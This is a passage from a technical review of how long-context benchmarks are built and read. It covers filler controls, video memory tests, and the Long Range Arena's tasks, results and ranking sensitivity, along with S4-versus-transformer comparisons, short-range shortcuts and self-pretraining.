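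Smaller patches can also make an image easier for a model to interpret. A model usually turns each patch into a single vector, so it must compress more detail into that vector when the patch is large. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (2025) found that smaller patches consistently improved accuracy across several vision tasks, given enough computation, in experiments with up to 50,176 tokens per image, or one per pixel of a 224-by-224 image. *Navigating Scaling Laws* found that patches 6 pixels wide still brought some gain but required an extremely large amount of computation, while patches 4 pixels wide did worse. A change in score between two patch sizes can therefore reflect changes in visual detail, computation, or the demands on reassembly or memory.

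Both views are right about part of the difficulty, and a control experiment can show which part matters more. The designer can keep the 4×4 grid and follow each of the 20 frames with 15 frames in which no event happens. This makes 320 frames of 16 tokens, or 5,120 tokens, the same length as the original video on a 16×16 grid. Every event is also about as far from the answer as it is in that video. If a model handles the version with extra frames but fails on the 16×16 version, distance alone doesn't explain the failure. Without this control, a drop in score as P rises shows only that the model has trouble with long patchified inputs.

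### Filler

The extra frames in that control are filler, meaning irrelevant tokens that separate the evidence from the answer and leave the evidence intact. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, illustrates the difference between adding filler and flattening an image. Researchers use it in two versions of nearly equal length, both of which appear in *ParaRNN*. In the flattened version, the model reads each picture as 1,024 pixels, with evidence right up to the end. In the padded version, it reads the picture as 32 whole rows, followed by 968 steps of random noise. Those 968 steps contain no evidence, so a model limited to them can only guess, with 10% accuracy.

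*Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (Salvador-Pomarol, Montanari and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the padded version an LSTM scored 11.6%, barely above guessing, while the best models scored between 57% and 61%. When the researchers varied the amount of noise, the accuracy of their own recurrent network stayed the same. They concluded that its score depended mostly on how well it extracted features from the 32 rows, rather than on how well it remembered them. Varying the noise would also help to interpret the LSTM's score. If the LSTM did well with no noise and worse as the noise grew, that would show it was failing to retain the information.

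Researchers disagree about how filler affects language models. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the facts and the question. They also asked the models to recite each problem word for word, to check that they could still find it. Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. That test used essays as filler, but accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space and when the researchers masked it so that the model could not attend to it. They concluded that length alone hurts performance.

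Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disagrees, at least for retrieval. The models had to report a four-digit code that one sentence in the input assigned to a common noun, such as "river". With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still scored 96–99%. When Liu masked the same filler, the score dropped to 48–54%. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, of a kind absent from the model's training, so Liu argues that the drop does not measure the effect of length.

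That is a good objection to masking as a control, but it doesn't fully answer Du and colleagues, whose tasks involve more than looking something up. Liu also tried multiple-choice questions with the same model, using 4,096 tokens of filler:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

Blank space was by far the worst filler, though it looks the most harmless. Liu didn't test visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens on these questions, so the losses that Du and colleagues found with visible essays at 30,000 tokens remain unexplained. A designer should therefore try several kinds of filler, including visible neutral text, before attributing a loss to length.

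Filler can also add events that the designer didn't intend. In another condition, Liu filled the space with sentences of the same form as the evidence, assigning random codes to nouns drawn from a list of 51. Longer inputs had more sentences that gave a second code to the noun in the question, with an average of 0.8 at 512 tokens and 50.5 at 32,768. These contradictions accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the models scored between 97% and 100% when there were no contradictions and between 25% and 52% when there was at least one. Liu's description of the prompts doesn't include a rule for choosing between contradictory codes, so part of this loss comes from an ambiguous question. A designer who wants later sentences to act as updates has to state a rule, for example that the most recent code is the valid one, and the added sentences then lengthen the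 task by adding events to it.

Slower playback is closer to pure filler, since showing every frame five times makes the input five times longer without adding information. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, slowed playback to check whether a video model was missing brief events, and the model's score barely changed.

### Longer in real time: mazes and Minecraft

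The last way to lengthen an input is to include more events. In *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models*, Po, Nitzan and colleagues (2025) tested models that generate video of an environment in response to a user's actions. Such models often forget what they have already shown, so when a player looks right and then left again, the original view has changed. Po and colleagues measured this with recordings of an agent exploring randomly generated 3D mazes, giving the models the agent's positions and views but no map.

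In the retrieval test, a model receives 400 frames of a walk and must then generate 400 frames of the same walk in reverse. Each generated frame shows a place from about two frames further back than the one before, so a single test covers distances from the most recent frame to about 800 frames earlier. In the reasoning test, the model receives 576 frames and generates 224 more as the agent continues with random actions, which can bring it back to familiar places from new angles.

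Po and colleagues compared the generated frames with the true ones using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. A higher ratio is better, and an increase of 10 decibels corresponds to a tenfold reduction in squared error. All the models had about 200 million parameters.

| Model | Retrieval | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on the full context | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| Po and colleagues' SSM with block-wise reading and local attention | 30.8 | 28.2 |
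| Transformer trained on 192 frames | 26.4 | 27.1 |
| SSM with ordinary reading order | 20.4 | 26.4 |
| SSM with ordinary reading order and local attention | 19.3 | 27.5 |

The short-context transformer retrieved accurately at distances within its training length but deteriorated quickly beyond it, while the block-wise SSM stayed accurate at all distances. The gaps on the reasoning test were much smaller. In the retrieval test, about three quarters of the generated frames show places from more than 192 frames back. A random continuation may not return to such distant places, and the agent may spend much of it among places it has just left. Even in a video that is long in real time, the designer has to make sure the path leads back to distant evidence.

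The same problem arises in training. Po and colleagues observe that neighbouring video frames are so alike that a model can learn to rely on them and ignore earlier ones. Their model is trained to remove noise from frames. In about half of the training examples, they left a long opening stretch clean and added noise only to the frames after it, which could make the distant past more useful than the recent past. Without this change, the model's reasoning score fell from 28.2 to 25.3.

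Reading order matters here too. In a flattened video, a patch and the same patch one frame later are a whole frame of tokens apart. Po and colleagues divided the frame into blocks and had the SSM read each block through time separately, which put the two patches only one block of tokens apart. This accounts for most of the difference between 19.3 and 30.8 on retrieval, although it also enlarged the model's memory by giving each block its own state. When they shrank every block to a single token, the reasoning score dropped to 23.1 because the SSM could no longer relate different parts of the scene.

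Po and colleagues also compressed the maze videos in space and time before the model processed them, because they had hundreds of frames of real experience to fit in and wanted as few tokens per frame as possible. This is the opposite of splitting images into patches to lengthen an input. This kind of test also takes a lot of training. For the reasoning test, they trained their model for 150,000 steps on 400-frame videos and then for another 250,000 on 800-frame videos, whereas a designer can lengthen a patchified task by changing one number.

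The Minecraft test was shorter, with 100 frames of context and 50 to generate. The block-wise SSM scored 17.8, against 15.8 for a transformer limited to 25 frames and 17.1 for an established video model with the same limit. Po and colleagues warn that 100 frames are often too few for the agent to see its surroundings, so the path may lead into places it hasn't seen, which no model could remember. They ran no retrieval test in Minecraft because the agent can't undo some of its actions, such as a jump.

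The mazes never change while the agent walks through them. A longer walk gives the model more places to remember, but nothing it has stored goes out of date. The test therefore measures recall over long periods, and a model could do well on it without being able to track a changing situation.

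## The Long Range Arena: its six tasks and its results

By 2020, researchers had published many efficient transformers, variants that save time and memory by not comparing every token with every other. Tay and colleagues noticed that each one came with results on a different set of tasks, so nobody could say which worked best. Some papers also pretrained their models, which made it hard to tell how much of a good score the architecture had earned. The Long Range Arena was meant to put all of these models through the same tests, and Tay and colleagues chose the tests with six aims in mind:

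| Aim | What it meant in practice |
|---|---|
| Generality | Every task asks for a label, because some efficient transformers can't generate text token by token |
| Simplicity | No pretraining and no data augmentation |
| Difficulty | Existing models should leave plenty of room for improvement |
| Long inputs | 1,000 to 16,000 tokens |
| Variety | Tasks with hierarchical structure, spatial structure and similarity judgements |
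| Accessibility | Light enough for researchers without industrial hardware |

The ban on pretraining means that a model learns only from each task's own examples.

### The six tasks

| Task | Input | Tokens | Answer | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ListOps | nested lists of digits and operations | up to 2,000 | a digit | 10% |
| Text | a film review, in bytes | up to 4,000 | positive or negative | 50% |
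| Retrieval | two research papers, in bytes | 4,000 each | whether a citation links them | 50% |
| Image | a greyscale photograph, in pixels | 1,024 | one of ten classes | 10% |
| Pathfinder | a 32×32 drawing, in pixels | 1,024 | whether a path joins two circles | 50% |
| Path-X | a 128×128 drawing, in pixels | 16,384 | whether a path joins two circles | 50% |

Tay and colleagues adapted these tasks from existing ones, none of which began as a test of memory over a long sequence. They lengthened the inputs by generating longer expressions, reading text as bytes or flattening images.

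**ListOps.** Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, wanted to know whether a network can learn to parse, meaning to work out which items belong together. Their expressions put lists inside lists. Each list opens with an operation, which takes the largest item, the smallest, the median, or the last digit of the sum (SUM_MOD). For example:

[SUM_MOD 3 [MAX 2 6] 5 [MEDIAN 9 1 4]]

1. The larger of 2 and 6 is 6, which leaves [SUM_MOD 3 6 5 [MEDIAN 9 1 4]].
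2. The median of 9, 1 and 4 is 4, which leaves [SUM_MOD 3 6 5 4].
3. The sum is 18, so the answer is 8.

A model that reads from left to right can't finish the outer sum until the last bracket. When it reaches the 1, it has to store the outer operation and its running total as well as the unfinished median list. Each further level of nesting adds another unfinished list, so a recurrent model needs memory in proportion to the depth. Nangia and Bowman's expressions had an average depth of 9.6. Their best LSTM scored 74.4%, while a network that received the bracket structure in advance scored 98.7% with a much smaller state, so the arithmetic was evidently easy once a network had the grouping.

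Tay and colleagues argued that a model has to access every token of their longer expressions. A model does have to follow the brackets, but many of the digits don't affect the answer. If the outer operation in the example were MAX, the answer would be 6, and the 3, the 5 and the median could be any other values up to 6 without changing it.

**Text.** The reviews come from the film website IMDb. Tay and colleagues included them because a model has to assemble characters into words, and words into phrases, before it can classify a review. They trained each model at four lengths, from 1,000 to 4,000 bytes, and reported the best result. A model's published score may therefore come from a version that read only 1,000 bytes of each review.

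**Retrieval.** The papers come from a computational linguistics collection. The model compresses each one separately into a single vector, and a small classifier then compares the two vectors. Tay and colleagues kept the tokens of one paper from attending to those of the other to test how well a model can summarise a long text. The two papers total 8,000 tokens, but the model reads at most 4,000 at a time.

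**Image.** This task uses the CIFAR-10 pictures described earlier, in greyscale. The stated difficulty is recovering the two-dimensional layout, but the model must also learn what the pixel values mean, because it receives the 256 shades of grey as unrelated symbols, without any indication that shade 100 is close to shade 101.

Tay and colleagues measured how much this missing information matters. Their ordinary transformer scored 42.44%. It reached 61.72% when given the two-dimensional offset between pixels, and 75.32% when they added a small convolution before it to combine each pixel with its immediate neighbours. Both changes break the Arena's rules, and neither would fix poor memory. Much of this task's difficulty therefore comes from learning how an image is laid out.

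**Pathfinder and Path-X.** The drawings come from *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018), which adapted an experiment from cognitive psychology. Each drawing has two circles and two long, curving paths made of dashes. The circles mark both ends of one path in a positive example, and one end of each path in a negative example.

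Both kinds of drawing therefore contain two circles and two long paths, and the area around each circle looks much the same. A model can't tell the two kinds apart by counting dashes or inspecting the circles, so it has to follow a path from one end towards the other. The drawings also contain distractors, which are shorter paths with a third as many dashes and no circles. A model can mistake their dashes for part of the path it is following. The scheme doesn't by itself guarantee that the circles are equally far apart in the two classes, so a designer would need to check this.

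Linsley and colleagues also controlled how much tracing a drawing required by using main paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes. Every recurrent model they tested became less accurate as the paths grew. Their own network, which repeatedly passes information between neighbouring parts of the image, needed 4, 6 and 8 rounds respectively to solve the three versions. This suggests that the task requires a chain of steps whose length depends on the path.

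The original Pathfinder drawings were 150 pixels wide, and Linsley and colleagues trained on 900,000 of them at each path length. The Arena's Pathfinder uses drawings 32 pixels wide and has 160,000 training examples, according to *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), a survey. Tay and colleagues added Path-X to see whether a model that solves Pathfinder would fail on essentially the same task at 16 times the length.

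### The 2020 results

Tay and colleagues tested eleven models, using the same settings, such as the number of layers, for every model on a given task. They warned that tuning each model separately could change the ranking. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and the average excludes Path-X.

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
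| BigBird | 36.1 | 64.0 | 59.3 | 40.8 | 74.9 | 55.0 |
| Ordinary transformer | 36.4 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 71.4 | 54.4 |
| Longformer | 35.6 | 62.9 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 53.5 |
| Synthesizer | 37.0 | 61.7 | 54.7 | 41.6 | 69.5 | 52.9 |
| Sinkhorn Transformer | 33.7 | 61.2 | 53.8 | 41.2 | 67.5 | 51.5 |
| Performer | 18.0 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 42.8 | 77.1 | 51.4 |
| Linformer | 35.7 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 38.6 | 76.3 | 51.4 |
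| Sparse Transformer | 17.1 | 63.6 | 59.6 | 44.2 | 71.7 | 51.2 |
| Reformer | 37.3 | 56.1 | 53.4 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 50.7 |
| Linear Transformer | 16.1 | 65.9 | 53.1 | 42.3 | 75.3 | 50.6 |
| Local attention | 15.8 | 53.0 | 53.4 | 41.5 | 66.6 | 46.1 |

Random guessing would average 34% on these five tasks, so all the models learned something, but not much. The best score on ListOps was 37%, and on Retrieval most models were within seven points of the 50% expected from guessing. No model scored above 50% on Path-X. Training on Path-X from scratch failed, and so did applying models that had already learned Pathfinder. Tay and colleagues kept the task in the suite as a challenge for later models.

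The models ranked differently by speed than by accuracy. On reviews of 4,000 bytes, Performer trained 5.7 times as fast as the ordinary transformer, while BigBird, the most accurate model on average, trained only 1.1 times as fast. Tay and colleagues concluded that no single design was best for everything.

### The benchmark lottery

The averages in the table span only nine points, and much of that spread comes from ListOps, where four models scored between 15% and 19% and the other seven between 33% and 38%. A 20-point gap on one of the five tasks moves the average by four points. On the Image task, the best and worst models differ by about six points, which moves the average by little more than one.

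Two of the Arena's lead designers soon examined how far its ranking depends on the choice of tasks. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, recalculated the top three for different combinations of the same published scores:

| Tasks included | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | BigBird | Ordinary transformer | Longformer |
| All but ListOps | Sparse Transformer | Performer | BigBird |
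| All but Pathfinder | Ordinary transformer | BigBird | Longformer |
| ListOps only | Reformer | Synthesizer | Ordinary transformer |
| Text only | Linear Transformer | Performer | Ordinary transformer |
| Image only | Sparse Transformer | Performer | Ordinary transformer |
| Pathfinder only | Performer | Linformer | Linear Transformer |

BigBird has the best overall score but doesn't come first on any single task. Seven of the eleven models come first on at least one combination of tasks. Dehghani and colleagues found similar changes in ranking in other well-known benchmark suites and argued that a method can look superior partly because the community happened to choose tasks that suit it. They also objected that averaging favors all-round models, although a user may need a model for only one kind of task.

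Some of the reversals are between models that were practically tied. Without ListOps, the top three averages are 59.78, 59.76 and 59.75, and retraining the models could easily change their order. Other reversals reflect real differences in what the models can do. Performer, for example, leads on Pathfinder but gets about half the best score on ListOps. In both cases, a lead of a point or two on the overall average is weak evidence of which model is better at using distant context.

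### S4 and the jump to 86%

The next large improvement came from outside the transformer family. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced S4, an SSM that applies the same update, with the same A and B, at every step. Its output is then a weighted sum of past inputs, and the weight on an input depends only on how far back it lies:

yₜ = Σⱼ (C Aʲ B) xₜ₋ⱼ

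Here C is a set of learned weights that maps the state to the output. This has the same form as the memory functions that Jiang and colleagues used to generate tasks, except that the model has to learn the weights. In training, a computer can calculate all the weights at once and apply them as a single filter of the same length as the input.

The weights contain the powers Aʲ, which tend to vanish or explode as j grows. To address this, Gu and colleagues derived the starting value of A from a mathematical theory of how a state can keep a compressed history of all its past inputs. They report that in an earlier SSM, replacing a random A with this one raised accuracy on pixel-by-pixel digit recognition from 60% to 98%. The full model stacks several such layers with nonlinear functions between them, and averages the outputs over all positions before choosing a label.

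The first version of S4 averaged 80.48% on the Arena's six tasks and scored 88.10% on Path-X, where every earlier model had performed at chance. A later version raised these scores to 86.09% and 96.35%. Gu and colleagues describe the changes as minor adjustments to the training settings, whereas Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2022) say in *Mega* that the second version used larger models and better tuning. Either way, the score on film reviews rose from 76% to 87% with no change in the basic design.

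Ma and colleagues then reached 88.21% with MEGA, which combines the two approaches. Before applying attention, it blends each token with a moving average of the tokens around it, in which a token's weight falls exponentially with distance. Ma and colleagues note that this moving average is a simplified SSM. Other SSMs did about as well. For example, *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) reports that the S5 model averaged 87.4% and scored 98.5% on Path-X.

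| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Average of five | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 2020 | 36.4 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 71.4 | failed | 54.4 | 53.7 |
| Ordinary transformer, retrained by Ma and colleagues | 37.1 | 65.2 | 79.1 | 42.9 | 71.8 | failed | 59.2 | 57.7 |
| S4, first version | 58.4 | 76.0 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 88.1 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
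| S4, later version | 59.6 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 84.0 | 86.1 |
| MEGA | 63.1 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 86.3 | 88.2 |

The last two columns need care because papers calculate the average in different ways. Tay and colleagues left out Path-X, so the ordinary transformer averages 54.39%. Gu and colleagues counted a failure on Path-X as 50%, which lowers that average to 53.66%. This method lowers any average above 50% and raises any below it, so the local attention model's average rises from 46.06% to 46.71%. Ma and colleagues' table uses five-task averages for the transformers and six-task averages for S4 and MEGA.

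The later S4 leads the retrained transformer by about 25 points when averaged over five tasks and 28 over six, so it ranks higher either way. But including or excluding Path-X changes S4's own average by two points, which is also MEGA's lead over S4. A reader who compares averages from different papers could easily mistake a difference in how they were calculated for progress.

The retrained transformer scored 22 points higher on Retrieval than the transformer in the 2020 table, while its other scores hardly changed. Many later papers copied the 2020 scores as their baseline, which Tay and colleagues had explicitly allowed, so they compared their new models with a transformer that could have done much better on Retrieval.

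### How the scores became an argument for SSMs

Gu and colleagues presented the results as evidence that SSMs handle long-range dependencies in a way that transformers do not. S4 beat every transformer on every task, so its lead couldn't be due to the choice of tasks, which had concerned Dehghani and colleagues. It was also the first model to learn Path-X. On inputs of 4,096 tokens, it trained about five times as fast as an ordinary transformer of the same size and used less than a tenth of the memory.

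They also plotted filters from a model trained on Path-X. Those in the first layer covered only a few rows of the drawing, while those in the last layer spanned all 16,384 positions. This is good evidence that S4 can learn to combine information across the whole input, but it describes only one trained model, as do the attention distances that Tay and colleagues measured.

The argument was influential. According to *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023), Transformers' poor scores on the Arena became a prime motivation for new architectures. Four years after S4 appeared, *W4S4* (2025) still cited S4's success on Path-X when presenting SSMs as strong alternatives for long sequences.

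One objection is that the models compared were not the same size. Tay and colleagues allowed researchers to reuse the 2020 table only if they kept the model size unchanged. On the Image task, S4 had six layers and the transformers had three. On ListOps, however, the first S4 had as many layers as the transformers and was only a quarter as wide, yet it scored 58% against their 37%. Model size can't explain that result, though differences in training might.

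A more serious problem is that S4's lead did not extend to ordinary text. Gu and colleagues also trained S4 to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles and scored it by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts each word. S4 had a perplexity of 20.95, slightly worse than the 20.51 of a comparable transformer. A model can therefore lead by 30 points on the Arena and have no advantage on the task for which people most often use transformers. This doesn't refute the claim about long-range dependencies, since nearby words decide most predictions of this kind.

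Researchers still use the suite, though not always in the same form. *LUNA* (2025) follows the official settings and replaces only the attention layers, which comes close to the controlled comparison Tay and colleagues intended. *WaveSSM* (2026) reports that its models beat S4 on four of the six tasks but can't feasibly run Path-X. That limit suggests the longest task fits poorly with the suite's original aim of accessibility.

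*Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) describes the Arena as having five tasks and omits Path-X. It reports 60.38% on ListOps, more than 20 points ahead of the next-best model in its comparison. MEGA had scored 63.14% on that task in 2022, so the size of the lead depends on which earlier models the table includes.

The strongest challenge to the argument for SSMs came from a change in training. Amos and colleagues pretrained a transformer with standard layers to predict hidden tokens in each task's own training inputs, before training it on the labels. It averaged 86.21% on the six tasks, slightly above S4's published score.

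## Short-range cues and training effects in Long Range Arena scores

The transformer that caught up with S4 used the same kind of attention as the transformers that did badly in 2020, so the low scores can't be due only to an inability to use distant tokens. Later work points to two other causes. Short-range cues are enough to answer many of the Arena's examples, and some architectures learn them faster than others. The training sets are also small enough for a flexible model to memorise them without learning the task.

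### Convolutions with a limited reach

Miralles-González and colleagues looked for short-range cues by training convolutional networks that can't relate distant tokens. The kernel size is the number of tokens that a layer's filter covers, so a kernel of 5 takes in the token itself and two on either side. The reach grows with the number of layers:

reach on each side = number of layers × (kernel size − 1)/2

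The networks had four layers for the two text tasks and six for the others. With a kernel of 5, each output on a film review depends on 4 × 2 = 8 bytes on either side, a window of 17 bytes or about three short words. With a kernel of 61, each output on an image depends on 6 × 30 = 180 pixels on either side, which is less than six rows up and down because the images are 32 pixels wide.

| Kernel size | Reach on images, Pathfinder and ListOps | Image | Pathfinder | ListOps | Reach on text | Text | Retrieval |
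|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 46.6 | 51.8 | 45.2 | 8 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| 7 | 18 | 49.1 | 51.4 | 49.3 | 12 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| 11 | 30 | 64.5 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 20 | 90.6 | 90.4 |
| 21 | 60 | 70.3 | 52.0 | 52.3 | 40 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| 31 | 90 | 79.8 | 51.2 | 52.9 | 60 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| 61 | 180 | 83.6 | 72.3 | 52.7 | 120 | 85.4 | 89.0 |
| MEGA | whole input | 90.4 | 96.0 | 63.1 | whole input | 90.4 | 91.3 |

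On film reviews, the 17-byte window reaches 98% of MEGA's score, and slightly wider windows match MEGA. On Retrieval, where the model must tell whether one paper cites another, the 17-byte window comes within a point of MEGA. A longer reach doesn't help on either task, and the widest kernel does worst on reviews. It has about twelve times as many filter weights as the narrowest, so it may have overfitted. Because wider kernels have more weights in this experiment, small differences between neighbouring rows are hard to interpret.

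Image scores rise more gradually with kernel size. With a kernel of 11, each output depends on a window of 61 pixels, less than two rows of the picture. The network still scores 64.5%, compared with 42% for the 2020 transformer, which could compare any two pixels. With a kernel of 61, the network reaches 92% of MEGA's score.

On Pathfinder, by contrast, the networks score near chance at every kernel size up to 31 and reach only 72.28% at size 61, compared with MEGA's 96.01%.

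### Local features, averaged over the whole input

These networks average their outputs over all positions before choosing a label, so every part of a review contributes to the answer even though each output depends on only a 17-byte window. A window containing "loved it" can shift the average toward a positive label, and one containing "so boring" can shift it toward a negative label. A network can solve the majority task in the same way.

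The experiment therefore shows that averaged local features are enough for high scores on the text tasks, but not that a model could ignore most of the review. Testing that would require training a model on only the last few hundred bytes. Miralles-González and colleagues are right that most of the performance "comes from short-range dependencies" if a dependency means a relation between tokens. But a review full of praise that ends with a neutral sentence about the cast could still have a large long-range gain.

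An experiment with transformers seems at first to contradict these results. Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, divided the input into blocks and let each token attend only to tokens in its own block. Accuracy on Image, Text, ListOps and Pathfinder fell significantly as the blocks shrank. But their scores for blocks of 128 tokens show that the loss is very uneven:

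| Attention | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 53.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Blocks of 128 tokens | 46.2 | 79.1 | 83.8 | 64.9 | 54.6 |

Restricting attention to 128 bytes barely reduced the transformer's performance on reviews but eliminated nearly all of it on Pathfinder, which is consistent with the convolution results. The losses at narrower widths show that this transformer used wider context when it was available, but not that the task requires it, since the convolutions scored higher on reviews with a much smaller window.

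### How far guessing goes on ListOps

ListOps scores in 2020 fell into two clusters, 15–19% and 33–38%, and two guessing rules account for them. Miralles-González and colleagues calculated that a model gets about 17% by always answering 0, or always answering 9. It gets about 36% by giving the most common answer for the outermost operation, which is 0 for MIN, 9 for MAX and 4 for MEDIAN. Answers are evenly spread only for sums modulo 10.

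A simplified case shows where these numbers come from. Suppose the outermost list holds eight random digits and the four operations are equally common. The largest digit is 9 with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. A model that always answers 9 is right on 57% of the MAX lists, 10% of the sums and almost none of the others, or about 17% overall. A model that recognises the operation and gives its most common answer is right on 57% of the MAX lists, 57% of the MIN lists, 24% of the MEDIAN lists and 10% of the sums, or 37% overall.

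The second rule requires only one token, the operation that opens the expression. This is the most distant token for a recurrent model that answers after the last bracket. Such a model can therefore score 36% by using distant information without calculating anything.

The best models on the Arena score about 63%, and they haven't fully learned the task either. Miralles-González and colleagues compared one such transformer with the rule based on the outermost operation. The transformer did better than the rule on MIN, MAX and MEDIAN but was still at chance when the outermost operation was a sum. It seemed to have learned when to predict something higher or lower than the most common answer. If sums are a quarter of the examples, a model that is at chance on them and scores 63% overall must be right on about 81% of the rest. A perfect score on the other three operations would raise its overall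 score to only 77.5%.

Sums modulo 10 are harder than finding the largest item in a list because one wrong argument changes the sum, just as one wrong bit changes a parity. A model can often still name the largest item after misreading several others.

Models designed for nested structure do better on ListOps. In *Beam Tree Recursive Cells*, Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) trained models on ListOps expressions of at most 100 tokens, with up to five arguments per list, and tested them on the Arena's version, which has up to 2,000 tokens and ten arguments per list. Ordered Memory, a recurrent network with a memory suited to nesting, scored 80.1%, 17 points above MEGA, which was trained on the Arena's own long expressions. The different training sets make this an unfair comparison under the Arena's rules, but the result shows that a model can learn most of what the task requires from short inputs.

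The same experiments separate the effect of length from that of the number of arguments per list. A network given the correct bracket structure in advance was tested on expressions ten times longer than those in training. It scored 100% on expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens when each list had at most five arguments, as in training. With ten arguments per list, its score fell to 80.5% on expressions of 100 to 1,000 tokens. Chowdhury and Caragea describe this drop as a previously unknown failure. The Arena's version of ListOps increases both length and the number of arguments.

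### A ListOps in which depth matters

A ListOps expression can be nested three levels deep but require only one level of computation, because some arguments can't affect the answer. For example, [MAX 9 [MIN 4 [MEDIAN 2 7 5]]] equals 9 whatever the inner lists return, since no ListOps value exceeds 9. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, generated a version of ListOps in which an expression of depth K requires computation down to level K. They trained models on depths 1 to 5 and tested them on depths 7 and 8, so a model had to apply familiar operations in longer chains than it had seen.

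| Model | Depths 1–5 | Depths 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 100% | 57% |
| LSTM | 99% | 71% |
| Transformer | 98% | 74% |
| Transformer with relative positions | 98% | 79% |
| Neural Data Router | 100% | 99% |

All five models appear equally competent on expressions of the depths they trained on, but their scores differ on deeper ones. A single test set that mixed these depths would have hidden the difference.

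The Neural Data Router adds a gate to the transformer that lets each position pass through a layer unchanged until its inputs are ready. It also changes attention to favour the nearest token that matches a position's query. The model can then evaluate an inner list before using its result in the outer list. Csordás and colleagues also used enough layers to compute the deepest chain of operations.

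The repair guarantees that the deepest level affects the answer, but not that every argument does, and it doesn't by itself remove the uneven distribution of answers that MIN, MAX and MEDIAN produce. The expressions have at most 50 tokens, so the test measures depth of computation but not how well a model handles long sequences. A designer who wants to test both could put filler between the tokens.

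### Pretraining on the benchmark's own inputs

Short-range cues explain how a model can score well without relating distant tokens, but not why transformers, which can also learn local patterns, scored so badly. In a 2024 ICLR paper, Amos and colleagues traced much of the difference to training from scratch. They added a stage called self-pretraining, in which the model has to restore half of the pixels in an image, 15% of the bytes in a text or 10% of the tokens in a ListOps expression before it sees any labels. Although the Arena bans pretraining, this method is consistent with the purpose of the ban because it uses no outside data.

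| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of the 2020 size, self-pretrained | 59.8 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 74.2 | 88.5 | 87.7 | 81.3 |
| Larger transformer, from scratch | 47.9 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 76.6 | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| Larger transformer, self-pretrained | 61.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 86.0 | 94.2 | 93.0 | 86.2 |
| S4, self-pretrained | 61.3 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 86.8 |

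With self-pretraining, the average score of a transformer of the original size rises from 53.66%, its 2020 result, to 81.34%. The larger transformer's average rises from 74.28% to 86.21%. S4 gains less than a point on average, so its lead over the larger transformer shrinks from about 12 points to half a point. On a version of Path-X with 256×256 drawings and 65,536 tokens, however, self-pretraining raises S4 from 67.82% to 87.11%. Transformers required too much compute to run at that length.

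The larger transformer's score of 84.7% on Path-X when trained from scratch is puzzling, because an appendix reports that transformers trained from scratch on this task never exceeded 52%, even on the training data. The two results may refer to different versions of the model. If the larger transformer also fails on Path-X, its average is about 68.5%, counting Path-X as 50%, and the benefit of pretraining is larger than the headline figure.

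Self-pretraining adds computation, so Amos and colleagues tested whether training longer on the labels would work as well. They fixed the total number of passes through the data at 150 for images and 30 for reviews, and used a fifth of them for pretraining.

| Model and task | All passes on labels | A fifth on pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Image | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Transformer, Text | 79.1 | 90.2 |
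| S4, Image | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| S4, Text | 87.5 | 89.5 |

The transformer still gains from pretraining when total training compute is held equal, though this comparison covers only two of the six tasks. Most of the models trained from scratch had memorised their training examples, fitting them almost perfectly, so more of the same training could hardly have helped. Pretraining gave the models a starting point from which they generalised better.

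It isn't always obvious what the model learns in pretraining. The numbers in a ListOps expression are random, so a model can rarely work out a hidden one, but pretraining still raised the score by nearly 14 points. The brackets are more predictable, and learning to restore them may teach a model which items belong together. Pretraining on general text is less effective. Pythia 70M, a small language model pretrained on a large text collection, averaged only 68%.

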